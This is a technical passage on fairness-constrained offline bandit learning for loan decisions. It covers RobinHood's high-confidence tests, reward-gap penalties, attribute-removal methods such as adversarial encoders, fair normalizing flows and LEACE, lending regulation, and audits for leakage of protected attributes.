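The user can build g by applying arithmetic, absolute values and maxima to any averages that can be estimated without bias from the records. This covers equal opportunity, equalized odds and less common measures, such as the share of applicants who would get a different decision if only the race in their record changed. The user can constrain several measures at once, each with its own δ.

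RobinHood then splits the records in two. It uses the first part to search for a candidate policy that has a high estimated reward and looks likely to pass a later test. For the test, it uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g, a number that g exceeds with probability at most δ. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the lender can fall back on a policy it already knows to be fair or use none. The experiments used 40% of the training records for the search and 60% for the test.

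The records are split because a search can find policies that only look fair. Suppose the search considers 100 slightly unfair policies, each with a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the lender tested them all on the same records and the results were independent, at least one would pass with probability 99%, and a search for passing policies would find it. If the lender instead tests only the chosen policy, on fresh records, its chance of passing by luck stays at 5%. For the same reason, a lender whose candidate fails shouldn't keep testing new ones on the same records. Ten attempts at 5% each could raise the risk of passing an unfair policy to 50%.

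Metevier and colleagues prove that, for each measure, the probability of returning a policy that violates it is at most δ. An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would also meet this bound, so they also prove that if some policy is fair by some margin, the probability of returning a fair policy approaches 1 as the records accumulate. The theorem doesn't specify how many records this takes. When the tolerance, δ and the dataset are all very small, there may be no useful algorithm with such a guarantee, as *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) notes for a related problem.

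The 95% guarantee limits how often the whole procedure releases an unfair policy, not the share of released policies that are unfair. If 100 lenders all submit unfair candidates, about five may pass, and all five certificates would be wrong.

### The test by hand

Suppose the candidate policy accepts 50% of group A and 45% of group B in the test records. The lender computes these rates by applying the policy to the features of everyone who applied, so it doesn't need outcomes or weights. The allowed gap is 0.10 and δ is 0.05.

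Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval for the average of n independent values between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. If the lender spends half of δ on each group, each interval extends

√(ln(2/0.025) / 2n)

to either side of the measured rate. With 1,000 records per group, this margin is 0.047. The true rate could be as high as 0.547 in group A and as low as 0.403 in group B, so the gap could be as large as 0.144. The bound on g is 0.044, and the answer is "no solution found". With 4,000 records per group the margin is 0.023, the gap is at most 0.097 and the policy passes.

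The lender would need about 3,500 per group to pass. If the measured gap were 0.09 instead of 0.05, the lender would need about 88,000, because the margins would have to fit into the remaining 0.01.

Intervals based on Student's t-test are narrower because they use the actual spread of the data. With them, about 2,000 records per group would be enough. But they assume that averages are normally distributed, which is only approximately true, so the guarantee is also approximate. The RobinHood experiments used these intervals.

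The same intervals can be used to test a ratio. With 4,000 records per group, the rate in group B is at least 0.427 and the rate in group A is at most 0.523, so the ratio is at least 0.82. The policy therefore passes the 80% rule, which a tutorial on Seldonian ML, the website of a software library for such tests, defines as a minimum ratio of 0.8. Another tutorial on the site requires a ratio of 0.9 with 95% confidence. The candidate would fail that test because its lower bound is only 0.82, even though its measured ratio is exactly 0.9.

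### The burden of proof

Some audits instead start by presuming that the model is fair. For example, *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes a procedure that certifies a model as fair unless the data reject the hypothesis that there is no difference between groups. The table shows the results of an ordinary significance test of equal rates, with a 5% threshold, for the same measured rates of 0.50 and 0.45.

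| Records per group | Upper bound on the gap | RobinHood's test | p-value for equal rates | Audit that assumes equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.346 | No solution found | 0.48 | Fair |
| 1,000 | 0.144 | No solution found | 0.025 | Unfair |
| 4,000 | 0.097 | Policy returned | Below 0.001 | Unfair |

With 100 records per group, the audit certifies the policy because there is hardly any evidence, but with 4,000 it rejects a policy whose gap is almost certainly within the tolerance. This kind of audit gives a lender a reason to keep few records on group B, whereas RobinHood's test gives it a reason to collect more.

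*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares high-probability guarantees like RobinHood's with conformal ones, which also turn a tolerated level of risk into a constraint on the algorithm. It concludes that neither kind is better in every respect. High-probability guarantees are more conservative but protect against worst-case outcomes. It also notes that algorithms of RobinHood's type cannot regulate a policy that someone else trained. A lender that buys its scoring rule from a vendor could still run the second half of RobinHood, the test, on that rule, but would have no way to repair the rule if it failed.

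### Tutorials, credit and reoffending

Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood in three settings, each with a 5% limit on failures. They compared it with POEM and Offset Tree, two standard offline learners that ignore fairness, and with a naive version of RobinHood that uses all the records to search for a fair policy and has no separate test.

In the first setting, people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each received a randomly chosen tutorial on an invented mathematical operation and then answered ten questions about it. A policy was fair if women's expected score was no lower than women's average in the data and men's was at most half a point below men's average. One experiment used two ordinary tutorials and roughly equal numbers of men and women. The other added a tutorial that explained the operation clearly to men but gave women a false definition, and it reweighted the data to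 represent 80% men and 20% women. Each experiment had 30 trials.

The misleading tutorial had the highest average score because the men's high scores outweighed the women's scores of nearly zero. For example, if men scored 9 and women 0, the average would be 7.2, which beats a tutorial on which everyone scores 7. POEM and Offset Tree often chose the misleading tutorial, however much data they had. RobinHood frequently chose a tutorial that met the fairness constraints and scored well. In the experiment with two ordinary tutorials, where fairness and high scores did not conflict, RobinHood did about as well as the unconstrained learners.

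The second setting used German credit records with 20 features per applicant. The policy earned 1 for approving someone with good credit or refusing someone with bad credit, and lost 1 otherwise. The constraint compared approval rates for men and women over 50 trials. As printed, this constraint is impossible to satisfy. It requires the larger of the two ratios between the approval rates to be at most 1 + ε. The figure caption and the appendix both give ε = −0.8, which makes the limit 0.2, but the larger ratio is never below 1. The intended rule was probably that the smaller ratio should be at least 0.8, as in the software library.

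A second credit experiment, also with 50 trials, allowed a difference of 0.23 in approval rates. This is a loose limit, but the dataset is small. The largest training set had 400 records, of which 240 were used for the test. If half of those were women, Hoeffding margins would add 0.27 to the measured gap, so no policy could pass. Student's t would add about 0.21 at approval rates near one half.

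The third setting used the COMPAS records, with six features per person and an allowed difference of 0.1 between Black and white defendants, again over 50 trials. The label was COMPAS's own risk rating rather than whether the person reoffended, so a policy that did well had learned to imitate COMPAS. In both the credit and COMPAS experiments, RobinHood found fair policies with competitive rewards where such policies existed.

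The paper plots failure rates against the 5% limit but does not give the numbers. Metevier and colleagues report that RobinHood returned fair policies with high probability in every experiment, given a reasonable amount of data. In every experiment, the naive version failed too often until it had enough records, and the number it needed varied and could not be known in advance. POEM and Offset Tree came close to the limit in some experiments because the most rewarding policies happened to be fair. There were too few trials to confirm the 5% limit for RobinHood. Even with no failures, 30 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, and 50 trials with a rate of up to 5.8%. The proof is the evidence for the limit, and the experiments mainly show that the algorithm can return useful policies from realistic amounts of data.

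### Limiting the gap in rewards

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019) suggested comparing RobinHood with a simpler method that trains a policy by gradient descent and penalises unfairness during training. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) develops such a method. It maximises the average reward while keeping the gap between the two groups' average rewards to at most ε. The user can set ε to the old policy's gap so that the new policy does not widen it.

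This constraint suits services whose reward is a benefit to the person, like the teaching videos in the first section. It suits a lender less well, because the lender's reward is its own profit, and equalising profit per applicant would not obviously help any borrower.

During training, the penalty grows while the gap exceeds ε and shrinks otherwise. This reweights the groups. With a net penalty of 0.3, for instance, training multiplies rewards by 1.3 in the group that is behind and by 0.7 in the group that is ahead. A net penalty above 1 would make the second multiplier negative, so training would favor actions that harm the group that is ahead. Guo and colleagues note that this may be undesirable, and a user can prevent it by capping the penalty.

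To estimate the rewards, the method combines importance weighting with a model that predicts the reward of any action. For each record, the estimate is

r̂(x, π(x)) + [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × (r − r̂(x, a))

where r̂ is the model's prediction. The first term is the predicted reward of the new policy's action, and the second uses the recorded reward to correct the model's error. Take the 1,000 applicants from the start of this section, whose loans earned 0.25 on average, and suppose the model wrongly predicts 0.10. The first term averages 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 per applicant. The 200 recorded loans each beat the prediction by 0.15 on average and count four times, which adds 0.12. The total is 0.20, the right answer. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are correct. It is also usually less noisy, because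 the weights multiply only the model's errors.

Guo and colleagues turned three classification datasets into bandit problems by giving a reward of 1 for choosing the correct label. Training without a fairness constraint widened the gaps between groups. On student grades, for example, the gap between students with more and less educated parents rose from 0.021 under random choices to 0.138 after training. The table shows averages over 30 runs on data logged by a random policy.

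| Data and groups | ε | Unconstrained: reward, gap | RobinHood: reward, gap | Guo and colleagues: reward, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, by education | 0.03 | 0.526, 0.086 | 0.137, 0.024 | 0.521, 0.033 |
| Drug use, by gender | 0.03 | 0.470, 0.081 | 0.123, 0.018 | 0.489, 0.046 |
| Income, by gender | 0.07 | 0.792, 0.165 | 0.757, 0.083 | 0.801, 0.061 |
| Income, by race | 0.05 | 0.805, 0.084 | 0.775, 0.035 | 0.798, 0.058 |
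| Student grades, by parents' education | 0.07 | 0.611, 0.138 | 0.507, 0.042 | 0.612, 0.049 |

The new method removed much of the gap with almost no loss of reward. RobinHood did very badly on drug use. With four possible labels, random guessing earns a reward of about 0.25, and its gap between the education groups was only 0.006. In this comparison, RobinHood maximised reward only when its bound met the limit, and otherwise tried only to lower the bound. It probably settled on policies that were wrong for nearly everybody, because rewards that hardly vary have narrow confidence intervals. A NeurIPS reviewer had already asked why the algorithm should not return a uniformly random policy when it finds nothing better. Raising ε to 0.05 increased RobinHood's reward to 0.501 for the education groups. For the gender groups, it then earned more than the new method (0.509 against 0.479) but had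 a wider gap (0.060 against 0.044).

The new method does not certify that a policy will stay within the fairness limit. Its theory shows that training converges, but doesn't bound the probability that the gap between groups exceeds the limit ε. On the drug-use data, with records logged by a different policy, the average gap between education groups was 0.058, nearly twice the limit of 0.03. This dataset is also too small to check that limit. It leaves about 560 records for testing, and with two groups of equal size, a policy with no true gap would show a gap of about 0.03 on average by chance.

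The two approaches can be combined. RobinHood's guarantee does not depend on how the candidate policy is found, so a lender could train a policy with the penalty method and then test it on records it has set aside. Guo and colleagues also suggest trying several values of ε and picking the best result. This is part of the search for a candidate, so the lender should finish it before using the test records.

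They also applied the method to 320,120 records of messages reminding patients to pick up prescriptions, where the policy chooses when to send each message. In the records, 73% of women and 69% of men responded. The estimated rates were 80% and 73% under an unconstrained policy, and 79% and 75% under the constrained one. Per 1,000 patients of each sex, the constraint therefore adds about 20 responses from men and loses about 10 from women, and both groups still respond more often than in the records. These estimates treat the old sending times as random because messages went out as soon as a prescription was ready. That assumption could fail if some patients' prescriptions tend to be ready at particular hours.

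Equal rewards do not imply equal decisions, or vice versa. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) aims for both and proves regret bounds for fairly simple classes of policy, such as linear rules and decision trees.

### Small groups, rare decisions and old records

The smaller group largely determines how much data a certificate needs. The test worked by hand would need almost 900 records from group B even if the lender had unlimited data on group A. If group B made up 5% of applicants, the test would need about 26,500 records, including 1,325 from group B. Because the search uses 40% of all records, the lender would need about 44,000 in total.

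Decisions that the old policy rarely or never made are harder to evaluate. Suppose the old policy refused everyone who earned under 20,000, and a new policy would accept them. The records contain no such loans, so the weighted sum includes nothing for them. If only 40% of these applicants would repay, each loan would lose 0.1 units on average, but the estimate would not include this loss. Importance weighting alone does not reveal the omission. A NeurIPS reviewer observed that Metevier and colleagues never state the usual assumption that the old policy gave every relevant action a nonzero probability. The assumption is implicit in their requirement that the user supply unbiased estimators. Guo and colleagues' proof assumes a minimum probability for every action.

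A certificate for acceptance rates avoids this problem, but a certificate for equal opportunity doesn't, because it depends on outcomes. If the old policy accepted everyone with a probability of at least 0.1, weights could reach 10 and Hoeffding margins for a weighted average could be ten times as wide, so keeping the same precision would take 100 times as many records. If loan officers made the old decisions, the lender also has to estimate the acceptance probabilities, and its estimates will be wrong if the officers relied on impressions they didn't record.

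RobinHood's guarantee also assumes that past and future applicants come from the same distribution. If the distribution changes, as when wages rose in group A's industries in the previous section, the certificate remains correct for the earlier applicants, but the policy may break the limit for new ones. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) addresses one such change, a shift in the mix of groups.

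Using finished loans makes this worse, because the outcomes of three-year loans come from people who applied at least three years ago. The lender can repeat a test of acceptance rates as soon as it has enough new applications, but it can't test true positive rates on those applicants until their loans have ended.

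## Removing the protected attribute from the data a policy sees

The methods described so far restrict the policy. A lender can instead transform applicants' features before any policy uses them, so that nobody can infer the protected attribute from the result. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* notes that this lets one team take responsibility for making the features fair while another builds the best predictor, and that both can reuse the same features for other tasks. If the removal is complete, every policy that uses only the transformed features accepts both groups at the same rate.

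### Why deleting the column is not enough

Suppose half of the lender's applicants live in a northern postcode and half in a southern one. Group A makes up 80% of the northern applicants, and group B makes up 80% of the southern ones. If the lender deletes the group column, guessing an applicant's group from the postcode will still be right 80% of the time. A policy that accepts only northern applicants would accept 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

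Deleting the postcode as well would help only partly, because a policy can combine weak proxies. If three other features each predict the group correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote among them is correct 78% of the time. The lender might also lose useful information about repayment.

To do better than deleting the attribute, the lender needs to know it for at least some people. Without that information, the lender can't tell which features act as proxies or check whether it has removed them.

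### What lenders may ask

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates lenders' collection of protected attributes through Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. Lenders must collect monitoring data for loans secured on the applicant's home, and some must also record the race, ethnicity and sex of small-business owners who apply for credit. The compliance date for the CFPB's revised rule on small-business data is January 1, 2028.

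The lender in this reference makes small personal loans, so it would probably collect the protected attribute mainly under the exception for self-tests. It must tell applicants that answering is optional and that it is asking to monitor its own compliance. Using the answers for an audit is consistent with that notice, but using them to train an encoder may not be.

According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes. It takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The law firm Greenberg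 Traurig's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), cautions that courts may not agree with the CFPB's interpretation. If they do agree, American lenders have less legal reason under ECOA to equalise acceptance rates.

The EU's AI Act treats systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must also restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex is not one of the special categories, so the ordinary rules on personal data apply to it. These conditions may have been amended since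 2024, so a lender would need to check the current text.

Because of these rules, it matters whether a method needs the attribute only for its training records or also for every new applicant.

### Groups as domains

Most methods for removing an attribute come from domain adaptation, the study of how to train a model on data from one source, or domain, and use it on another. A typical approach is to learn features that look alike in both domains, in the hope that a rule that works on one will work on the other. Fairness researchers apply this idea by treating each group as a domain.

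The approach rests on a bound by Ben-David and colleagues (2010). For any rule h from a chosen class of rules,

error in B ≤ error in A + ½ d(A, B) + λ

The divergence term, ½ d(A, B), is the largest difference between the groups in how often any two rules in the class disagree. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of the error rates in A and B that any single rule in the class can achieve.

The bound follows from comparing h with h*, the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong about somebody in group B, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. They disagree in B at most ½ d(A, B) more often than in A, and in A they disagree only when one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

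Training can reduce the error in A and the divergence, but λ depends on outcomes in both groups, and aligning the features can increase it. Suppose an encoder gives every applicant a 0 or a 1, and half of each group gets each value. In group A, the people with a 1 repay and the others default, while in group B the reverse is true. The divergence is zero, and accepting only people with a 1 makes no errors in group A but is wrong about everyone in group B. Here λ is 1, but a lender with hardly any repayment records from group B would not notice.

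λ also stays above zero when the groups have different base rates. Any rule that uses fully aligned features accepts the same share of each group, so it makes the errors that demographic parity makes unavoidable.

The guarantee for acceptance rates is simpler. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* shows that the gap between the groups' rates is at most half of a closely related divergence. For example, if both groups are equally common and the best possible guesser identifies the group from the features 60% of the time, no policy based on those features can have a gap above 0.20. This bound has no λ, so alignment can guarantee similar acceptance rates, but it can't guarantee equal accuracy for both groups.

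### An encoder against an adversary

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* trains four neural networks together. An encoder transforms the features, a decoder tries to reconstruct the original features from the result, a predictor estimates the outcome, and an adversary guesses the group. The objective is

αC + βD + γE

where C is the reconstruction error, E is the predictor's error, and D is larger the better the adversary guesses. Training adjusts the adversary to maximise D and the other three networks to minimise the whole sum, usually by alternating between the two. Without C and E, the encoder could simply give everyone the same features. Only E depends on outcomes, so a lender can include the people it refused when it trains the rest.

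Gradient reversal does the same thing in a single step. A layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the features on unchanged, but reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient on its way back to the encoder. If increasing a weight in the encoder would help the adversary, the update decreases it instead. The technique works for any unwanted attribute. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) applies domain-adversarial training to predicting age from gene activity in mice, where the tissue a sample comes from can mislead a model much as race or sex can. On data from a drug study, the trained model distinguished the baseline groups in every case, while conventional models failed in at least one.

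Adversarial training is often unstable. In *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, Knobbout (2022) traces this to the size of the updates. The adversary's signal is large but uninformative when its guesses are poor, and it becomes more informative but smaller as they improve. Knobbout therefore multiplies each update by the share of errors that the adversary avoids compared with always guessing the larger group. If that group makes up 60% of a sample, always guessing it is wrong 40% of the time. An adversary that is wrong 20% of the time avoids half of those errors, so the update is halved. Once an encoder has learned to hide some information, the algorithm freezes that encoder and trains another on its output.

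Knobbout also objects to the weights in the objective, because nobody knows in advance what a weight will do, it doesn't guarantee how well the attribute is hidden, and it is hard to justify to the people affected. A limit such as "a very competent adversary must not be right more than 60% of the time" is easier to explain. But a lender can test this limit only against adversaries it has thought of. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) reports an encoder that held the adversary it was trained against to 50% accuracy, while a different adversary reached 85%.

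### Penalising the distance between groups

A lender can avoid the contest between networks by using a fixed formula for the distance between the groups' features. A common choice is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are the transformed features of two random members of group A, b and b′ are those of two random members of group B, and k measures how similar two sets of features are. A common choice is k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/2), which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Training then minimises the encoder's prediction error plus a multiple of MMD².

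Suppose half of group A has a feature value of 0 and the other half has 2, while everyone in group B has 1. The groups have the same average but different distributions. The average similarity is 0.568 within A, 1 within B and 0.607 between the groups, so MMD² is about 0.35, and training would pull the distributions together.

With no adversary to train, the lender only has to minimise one function, but it has to choose the similarity measure. If the measure falls off too slowly with distance, MMD detects little more than differences in averages. If it falls off too fast, nearly all pairs look unrelated and the estimate is mostly noise. Even when MMD is small, some adversaries may still guess the protected attribute well. Balunović and colleagues find a similar problem in a method based on the Wasserstein distance. Its guarantee covers only adversaries whose output changes gradually with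 the features, whereas the best adversary's guess generally switches abruptly from one group to the other.

### Fair normalizing flows

Balunović and colleagues wanted a limit on accuracy that holds for every adversary. They encode each group's features with a separate normalizing flow, an invertible network whose effect on probabilities can be calculated exactly. If the lender knows how common each set of features is in each group, it can calculate how common each transformed value is in each group. When the groups are equal in size, the best possible adversary picks the group in which the value is more common. It is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest gap in acceptance rates that any rule based on the transformed features could produce.

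Training minimises a weighted sum of the prediction error and a smooth measure of the difference between the two transformed distributions. For features that fall into categories, no training is necessary, because the lender can sort the categories by how common they are in each group and match them in that order:

| Type of applicant | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried homeowner | 0.50 | 0.20 |
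| Salaried tenant | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Freelancer | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Before matching, Δ is 0.30 and the best adversary is right 65% of the time. Matching gives freelancers in group B the same code as salaried homeowners in group A, and salaried homeowners in B the same code as freelancers in A. This reduces Δ to 0.05 and the adversary's accuracy to 52.5%. But if freelancers are worse risks in both groups, a policy trained on group A would accept the wrong people in group B. Matching has then increased λ, even though the features are almost perfectly aligned.

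Balunović and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing people according to their predicted outcome and then matching categories within each part. They choose at random between this mapping and the simple one, and the probability of choosing each sets the balance between accuracy and fairness.

On a dataset of health records, the method reduced the gap in positive predictions from 0.39 to 0.08, and accuracy fell by 3.9%. On data about crime in American communities, where the attribute and the outcome are closely related, reducing Δ from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%. On the Adult census data, the calculated upper limit on any adversary's accuracy was 61%, and an adversary trained to test that limit reached 60%. The method's accuracy on the income task was 84%, compared with about 86% for three adversarial methods.

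Calculating the limit requires knowing how common each set of features is in each group, which the lender has to estimate. If each group's estimated distribution is within ε/2 of the true one, the true Δ exceeds the calculated one by at most ε, but the lender often can't calculate ε. The estimates are likely to be least accurate for a small group or when there are many features. The lender also needs to know every new applicant's protected attribute to choose the right encoder, so an American lender that isn't allowed to ask for it can't use the method.

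### Deleting one direction with LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) presents least-squares concept erasure, a method that takes less computation but has a narrower guarantee. It removes only the information about the group that linear predictors, which take a weighted sum of the features, can use. The paper proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess of the group if and only if every feature has the same average in both groups. The method equalizes these averages with the smallest average squared change to the features of any linear transformation with a constant shift.

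For two groups, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where μ contains the average features, Σ their variances and covariances, and c the covariance of each feature with the group. In practice there are three steps. The lender rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, deletes the one direction that is correlated with the group, and reverses the rescaling.

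The paper includes a dataset of four points, which can represent four applicants. Each has an income score and a postcode score, and the postcode score is 1 higher than the income score in group A and 1 lower in group B.

| Applicant | Group | Income, postcode | Rescaled | Direction deleted | Final features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 2 | 0.45, 1.34 | 0.89, 0.45 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | B | 1, 0 | 1.34, −0.45 | 0.89, 0.45 | 1, 1 |
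| 3 | A | −1, 0 | −1.34, 0.45 | −0.89, −0.45 | −1, −1 |
| 4 | B | −1, −2 | −0.45, −1.34 | −0.89, −0.45 | −1, −1 |

Both averages are zero. Income has a variance of 1, postcode a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. With the group coded as +1 and −1, the group's covariance is 0 with income and 1 with postcode, so c = (0, 1). The formula then subtracts (postcode − income) from the postcode score, which changes it from 2 to 1 for applicant 1 and from 0 to 1 for applicant 2. The two applicants now look identical, as they should, since they have the same income.

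Setting every postcode score to zero would hide the group just as well, but the average squared change would be 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE keeps the part of the postcode score that reflects income.

The lender needs the protected attribute only to fit the transformation, which it can then apply to applicants whose group it doesn't know. Fitting requires only averages and covariances, which the lender can update as new records arrive. On a set of short biographies, the method was about 100 times faster than one that searches for the direction by gradient-based training.

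LEACE removes all information about the group from the toy dataset, but it usually removes only the linear information. In the MMD example, group A has values of 0 and 2 and group B has 1, so the averages are already equal and LEACE changes nothing. A policy that accepts everyone above 1.5 would still accept half of group A and nobody from group B. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal acceptance rates, because a cut-off is not linear.

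LEACE can also remove too much. Suppose the lender has a single score, which averages 1 among people who would repay and 0 among people who would default, in both groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, the group averages are 0.60 and 0.40. Because the score is the only feature, LEACE can remove this difference only by deleting the score, which leaves the lender with no information about who would repay. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when outcome and group are associated, features that still carry a linear signal about the outcome can't have equal averages both across the whole groups and among people with the same outcome. Their variant equalises the averages only among people with the same outcome, so it would leave this score unchanged, but fitting it requires data on outcomes as well as the attribute.

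*LEACE* also uses the biographies to measure the difference between men's and women's true positive rates when a classifier predicts people's professions. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the erased features raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. A bandit keeps refitting its model, so 0.158 is probably the better guide to what a lender could expect.

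### When the policy chooses the training data

In a bandit, the lender has complete records only for people its policies accepted, and an encoder fitted to those people may not work for everyone who applies. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 60 of those in group A and 30 of those in group B have a steady salary. The lender's staff accept 50 people from group A, 40 of them with a steady salary, and 25 from group B, 20 of them with a steady salary. In both groups, 80% of the accepted people have a steady salary, so an encoder trained on these loans can leave that feature unchanged and still hide the group. A new policy that accepts everyone with a steady salary would then accept 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

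Fitting to accepted applicants can also create a difference between groups where none existed. Suppose credit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, but the staff accept people from group A above 0.4 and people from group B above 0.6. The average score among accepted applicants is then 0.7 in group A and 0.8 in group B. A variant of LEACE that uses each person's group equalises these averages by shifting everyone's score, which lowers scores in group B by 0.1 relative to group A. Because the staff demanded more of group B, its new applicants need a score 0.1 higher than group A's to get the same decision.

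The lender can avoid both mistakes by fitting the transformation to everyone who applied, since aligning whole groups requires only features and group membership, not repayment outcomes. Aligning people with the same outcome is harder because the lender doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. It could use the loans from an initial period in which it accepted everyone, or weight each loan by the inverse of its acceptance probability.

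LEACE is also less reliable when one group is small. He and colleagues note that its guarantee holds for the data used to fit it, but not necessarily for new people. With 400 records from group A and 25 from group B, the sampling error in the difference between the groups' averages is about a fifth of a standard deviation for each feature. An eraser fitted to so few people could leave or create a gap of that size.

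Removal also limits what the bandit can learn. If the best policy on the original features has a higher expected reward than the best policy on the transformed ones, exploration cannot recover the difference. Regret measured against the best policy on the transformed features does not include this loss. Whenever the lender refits the encoder, it also has to transform its old records again and recalculate its confidence intervals, because the new encoder can give the same applicant different feature values.

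### Removal combined with bandit learning

The closest work to a bandit with attribute removal is *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023), which learns a policy from logged decisions. The method first trains an encoder to keep information about outcomes while pushing an adversary, which predicts the group from the encoder's output, towards giving every group the same probability. It then freezes the encoder and learns a policy on its output, using the estimators from the previous section. Like those estimators, the method assumes that the old policy sometimes accepted and sometimes refused every kind of applicant, and that the recorded features explain the old policy's choices.

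They tested it on 3,000 simulated credit applications. The table shows the average reward when a model predicts the outcomes of each decision.

| Policy | Overall | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Attribute removed | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| Attribute removed, with a penalty on the gap in rewards | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Attribute removed, maximising the lower group's reward | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

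Removing the attribute reduced the difference in decisions between the groups by about 90%, but nearly all of the lost reward was lost by group 0, which already had the lower reward. A policy with equal decisions that used the true outcome functions also gave group 0 a reward of 0.01, so the training method did not cause the loss. The two groups presumably did best under different decisions, and a policy that could not distinguish them made the decisions that suited group 1. Maximising the lower group's reward brought group 0 back up to 0.73 but halved group 1's reward.

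The effect was much milder on data from an experiment that offered free health insurance to about 30,000 low-income adults in Oregon. Removing gender reduced its correlation with the policy's recommendations from 0.129 to 0.015. The estimated reward fell from 0.137 to 0.130, with small losses for both men and women.

The first step of this method could cause problems for a lender. As printed, the network that predicts outcomes takes the transformed features as input but not the decision. If the old policy refused most people of a certain type, their recorded profits are mostly zero, so training does little to make the encoder keep the features that separate good risks from bad ones in that group.

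*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) uses a causal model instead of an adversary. It requires a policy to make the same decision about a person as it would have made if that person had belonged to another group. The method estimates what each applicant's features would have been in every group, then builds new features that don't depend on the applicant's actual group. The lender can then use any ordinary method to learn a policy from them. In the toy dataset, applicant 1 from group A has scores of 1 and 2 and would have had scores of 1 and 0 in group B. Averaging each score across the two groups gives 1 and 1, the same result as LEACE. The lender needs to know every new applicant's group and needs a causal model that correctly describes how group membership affects the features. If people in group B live in cheaper postcodes because of their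 incomes, but the model treats group membership as the cause, the method will adjust the postcodes for an effect that group membership didn't have.

The offline method of Guo and colleagues from the previous section instead keeps the attribute among the features, so the policy can still treat groups differently where that helps both groups.

None of these three methods chooses whom to learn about as it learns. For a lender that does, the simplest design is probably to fit the transformation to everyone who applies during an initial period, freeze it, and run an ordinary bandit on the transformed features. Freezing the transformation keeps old and new records comparable, but if the mix of applicants changes, the groups' transformed features can start to differ again.

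## Testing whether removal worked and whether decisions became fairer

After removing a protected attribute, a lender needs to check whether anyone can still infer an applicant's group from the transformed features, and whether its decisions have become fairer. These checks need separate evidence, because a lender can still turn away far more good borrowers from one group than from the other when its features hide the group perfectly. Accepting applicants by coin toss, on the other hand, treats both groups equally even if the features reveal everybody's group.

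### Auditing for leakage

To check whether the features still reveal group membership, the lender freezes the encoder and uses it to transform the records of people whose group is known. It trains new classifiers to guess the group from some of the transformed records and tests them on the rest. Auditors usually report balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses in each group, averaged over the two groups, or AUC, which here is the probability that the classifier scores a random member of group A above a random member of group B. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

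Features still leak a protected attribute if any classifier can reliably predict it from them better than chance, so one classifier's failure doesn't prove that the attribute was removed. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges each removal method by the most successful of four kinds of attacker. One, logistic regression, is linear, and the other three, including a neural network, are nonlinear. The attackers tried to predict gender from the 512 numbers that a face-recognition system stores for each face. Without removal, logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 65.1% and the neural network 95.8%. After LEACE, logistic regression fell to 48.0%, but the neural network scored 96.0%. An auditor who tried only logistic regression would have wrongly concluded that LEACE had removed gender.

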